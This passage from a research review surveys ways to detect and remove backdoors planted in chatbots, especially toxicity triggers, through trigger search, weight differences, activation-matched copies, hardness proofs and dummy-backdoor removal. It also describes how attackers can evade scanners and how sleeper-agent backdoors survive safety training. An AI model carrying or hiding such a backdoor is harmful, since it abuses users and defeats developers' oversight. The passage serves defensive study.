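Methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found one. Instead, they found strings that make the model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. The word search had a similar problem on one backdoored eight-billion-parameter Llama, where the median random token had a success rate of 53%. The trigger for a toxicity backdoor should be easier to distinguish from random words, because adding a random word to a friendly message rarely makes a chatbot abusive.

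Some triggers depend on meaning rather than particular words. One backdoor in *ToxScreen*, trained on names for one American politician, also responded to the names of two others, with success rates of up to 97%. This makes a topic backdoor easier to notice, but its exact trigger harder to identify. Another type makes the model negative about a particular person whenever that person comes up, without any inserted trigger. *ToxScreen* describes it as the stealthiest attack in the collection, because a word search can't find it unless the defender already suspects that person. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports some success at reconstructing meaning-based triggers in models with toy backdoors, but the same methods failed in more realistic settings.

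### Reading the trigger from the weights

A developer may also be able to find the trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect to isolate what fine-tuning changed. Khilar then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary.

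The raw measurements are nearly useless, because fine-tuning amplifies much the same tokens whatever the data. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s_v$ with its mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ over a few clean fine-tunes:

$$z_v=\frac{s_v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

On two models of roughly 360 million parameters, the method ranked a token from the trigger first out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The backdoors made the models agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested, so the output varied. The method never examines the output, so varied abuse shouldn't be a problem in itself.

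Khilar also built two attackers that defeat the method. One keeps the backdoor training out of the early layers and disguises them, and the other adds a penalty to the training loss to keep the trigger's score low. Both need control over how the model is trained, which an attacker who controls only one side of the conversation doesn't have. The method may therefore suit chatbots that learn from dialogue better than the downloaded models it was designed for. The developer of such a chatbot already has a base model to subtract, and could use models from earlier rounds of training as the clean fine-tunes if those weren't poisoned too.

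Model size is a bigger problem, because Khilar doesn't claim that the results apply to models much above a billion parameters. Khilar also says the method is weakest on triggers made of common words, which an attacker would choose to get ordinary users to activate the backdoor.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) comes from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors. According to Khilar, it concluded that weight analysis works best on small models, when the defender has a reference set to compare them with, and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Khilar also cites a method for telling poisoned add-on weights from clean ones. Its score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at seven billion. Random guessing would score 0.5.

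The TrojAI report also covers trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to a likely trigger and the output it causes. In its language-model experiments, some triggers were split between the system prompt and the user's message, which resembles a conversation more than a single phrase does. But the outputs were fixed sentences, and the detection score counted how often the model produced the reconstructed sentence. That score would work poorly for a chatbot that words its abuse differently each time.

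### Comparing the chatbot with a clean copy

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method that assumes nothing about the trigger or the planted behaviour. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then give both models new prompts and calculate how far apart the activations $h_\ell$ are, summed over the layers $\ell$:

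$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\big\|h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|$$

A large difference suggests that the prompt is close to something the copy never learned. The defender reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for what they have in common.

One test model gives sexist replies to racist messages, making it the closest model in these detection studies to a chatbot with a toxicity backdoor. The method's ranking of 518 groups of prompts scored 0.78, on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first. A random order scored 0.28. For a model that outputs a fixed hateful sentence when triggered by an arbitrary string, the method scored 0.40 and a random order 0.17. Varied output evidently did not prevent the method from working. The method may do better when the trigger is a topic, because ordinary prompts can come close to a topic but rarely resemble an arbitrary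 string.

The method therefore complements Microsoft's scanner, which depends on text the model has memorised. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised poison in one of their own backdoored models.

The defender still needs prompts near the trigger, and the researchers made sure their test set contained a few. A chatbot developer could train the copy on conversations from before the latest round and test it on the new ones, which would contain the attacker's messages. But the new version will also differ from the copy on topics honest users have only recently raised, so the developer might have to read many harmless conversations.

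### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

No scanner can find every backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that somebody who builds a model can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, even one that reads all the weights. Efficient means that the test finishes in a reasonable time as the model grows. If $T$ is such a test and outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the definition requires that:

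$$\Big|\Pr[T(\text{backdoored model})=1]-\Pr[T(\text{clean model})=1]\Big|\approx 0$$

The test therefore does no better than one that ignores the model. Khilar explains that the proof covers certain two-layer networks with random weights. A dishonest builder can replace the weights with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Later papers extended this kind of result to other networks, including large image models.

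These proofs don't cover an attacker who only talks to the chatbot. The developer chooses the random numbers and runs the training, so the attacker can influence the weights only through examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this limits what an attacker can hide. The attacker can plant a trigger with examples only if ordinary training can learn to recognise it, and a defender with the weights should then be able to reconstruct the trigger.

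That argument means scanners aren't bound to fail, but existing ones may still miss the trigger. The proofs are more relevant to a developer who starts from somebody else's model, since whoever trained it could have hidden a backdoor before any user talked to it.

### Why safety training can leave a backdoor in place

Further safety training may not remove a backdoor whose trigger the developer can't find. The best-known evidence is the 2024 sleeper agents study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who planted backdoors and then applied standard safety training. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

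Training changes a model mainly where its replies differ from the desired ones. A backdoored model already behaves well when the trigger is absent, so safety training on data without the trigger has little to correct. Adversarial training can make matters worse, because if it finds prompts that merely resemble the trigger, the model can learn to misbehave only on the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training made the sleeper agents' backdoors harder to detect.

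Results vary widely in later studies. After fine-tuning on refusals, attacks still succeeded 24% to 88% of the time in one set of tests on an eight-billion-parameter Llama. Realignment with general safety data did little against some of the counselling backdoors. Large amounts of clean data nearly eliminated a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning test, but a developer can't assume honest conversations would do the same.

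### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

Two papers from June 2026 suggest a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know. The developer plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If different backdoors use the same internal mechanism, removing the known one should disable the unknown one too.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first looked for evidence of a shared mechanism. They measured how a trigger $t$ changes the activations $h_\ell$ in each layer, averaged over a set of prompts $D$:

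$$\Delta_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(x\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

They then scored how similar the directions of these changes were for pairs of triggers, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, scored 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as a string and a literary style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8. All the backdoors switched off refusals, so the similarity might partly reflect similar outputs. It persisted when the outputs differed, but they could check this on only four of 99 prompts.

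The defence needs little data. The developer first fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the known trigger, paired with harmful answers, and on 200 requests without it, paired with refusals. The developer then fine-tunes the model again on 200 triggered requests paired with refusals. The table shows how often, in per cent, the unknown backdoor still worked on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Planted backdoor, then removal |
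|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 | 57.58 | 1.01 |
| Literary style | 92.93 | 87.88 | 7.07 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78 | 24.24 | 2.02 |

The Qwen and Mistral models gave similar results. A variant in which the developer plants the backdoor during the original fine-tuning also worked on Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test the removal data without first planting the backdoor, so it isn't clear how much the planting contributes.

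Helpfulness scores stayed about the same or rose on two of the three main models, Llama and Qwen, but fell by 10% to 13% on Mistral. An older removal method, BEEAR, did much more damage. It cut the success rate of the random-string backdoor to 8.08%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of ten.

Deleting weights isn't a good alternative for backdoors that change a model's tone. *ToxScreen* tested it on models with a backdoor that makes replies strongly negative. Removing half of certain components lowered the attack success rate from 46% to about 26%, but it also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58% to about 44%. Removing 90% reduced accuracy on the knowledge test to chance, and the backdoor worked 61% to 81% of the time, more often than with nothing removed.

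### The planted backdoor has to match

The method of Iwahana and colleagues assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. To test what happens when this assumption is wrong, they took models whose unknown backdoor switches off refusals and planted another backdoor that adds an insult. The table gives the success rate of the unknown backdoor in per cent.

| Model | Matching aim, before removal | Matching aim, after | Different aim, before removal | Different aim, after |
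|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.77 | 1.01 | 79.80 | 61.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.82 | 2.02 | 82.83 | 48.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.81 | 1.01 | 82.83 | 83.84 |

This limitation is less serious for toxicity than for backdoors in general, because a developer worried about abusive replies can plant a backdoor that produces them. Iwahana and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an unknown backdoor made Mistral begin its replies with a set insult. Removing a planted backdoor that used the same insult cut the unknown backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1.5%, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell from 4.56 to 3.99.

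A real attacker's abuse would vary, but there is some reason to think the method could still work, since answers to harmful requests and wrong answers to maths problems also vary. When the attacker's backdoor caused wrong answers, removing a planted backdoor raised Llama's accuracy on triggered problems from 2% to 70.5%. It is less clear how similar the planted toxicity has to be to the attacker's. Removing a planted backdoor that produces insults might not remove one that makes the chatbot agree with bigots, and no one has tested this.

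The second paper, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), found that removing one backdoor sometimes also removes others that cause quite different behaviours. The researchers studied up to eight backdoors at once in each of six models with one to eight billion parameters. The backdoors switched the language, tone or letter case of the text, or produced a fixed sentence. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after that backdoor's trigger, then checked the effect on the others.

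On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switches to German also disabled the one that switches to French, as did removing the backdoors that change letter case. But the fixed-sentence backdoors largely survived when the researchers removed the other types. A control run on clean text left all the backdoors working, so the successes weren't due to ordinary forgetting.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by how each removal changes the model's activations. The target backdoor weakened more when this change was closer to the one produced by removing the target directly, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. The correlation supports the idea of a shared mechanism but doesn't help a defender choose what to plant, because the comparison requires knowing the target's trigger.

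The triggers may also have been too similar. Each was a sequence of three rare words, so the model might have learned to ignore such sequences. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. In most of the models, the researchers had planted all the backdoors together. A more realistic test used models that had acquired language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Removing a letter-case backdoor added later made those older backdoors less effective.

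Removing the backdoors changed scores on general tests by at most about two points. But the extra training used to plant them lowered the smaller Qwen model's general knowledge score from 60.3 to 54.0, and a developer who used this procedure might see a similar drop.

Neither paper tested an attacker who knows about the defence. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could try building a backdoor whose effect on the activations differs from the planted one's. That would be difficult for someone who only writes messages and never sees the model. A trigger split between turns of a conversation is a more realistic worry. Iwahana and colleagues removed backdoors with two-part triggers, but both parts were in the same prompt.

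### Checking every new version

Most of these methods probably need little enough computation for a developer to use them after each round of learning. Iwahana and colleagues took under nine minutes on one graphics processor to plant and remove a backdoor in a model of seven or eight billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison takes about as much computation as a short fine-tuning run. Microsoft's scanner only has to run the model, not train it. The word search in *ToxScreen* is much slower because testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million replies, but the developer could test only phrases from the new conversations.

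False alarms could be a bigger burden than the computing. A scan that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 20%. Even at 5%, a developer who scanned a clean chatbot every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Each would delay a release while somebody investigated. However, the developer can check a suspected toxicity trigger fairly quickly by putting it into a few hundred ordinary conversations with both the new version and the previous one.

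Removal with a planted backdoor avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on an alarm, so a developer could apply it to every version as a precaution. But the tests covered only a single use. If each round reduced helpfulness as much as it did on Mistral, the chatbot would soon be noticeably worse. The developer would also have to train the chatbot to be abusive each time, then check that the removal had worked before letting anyone talk to it.
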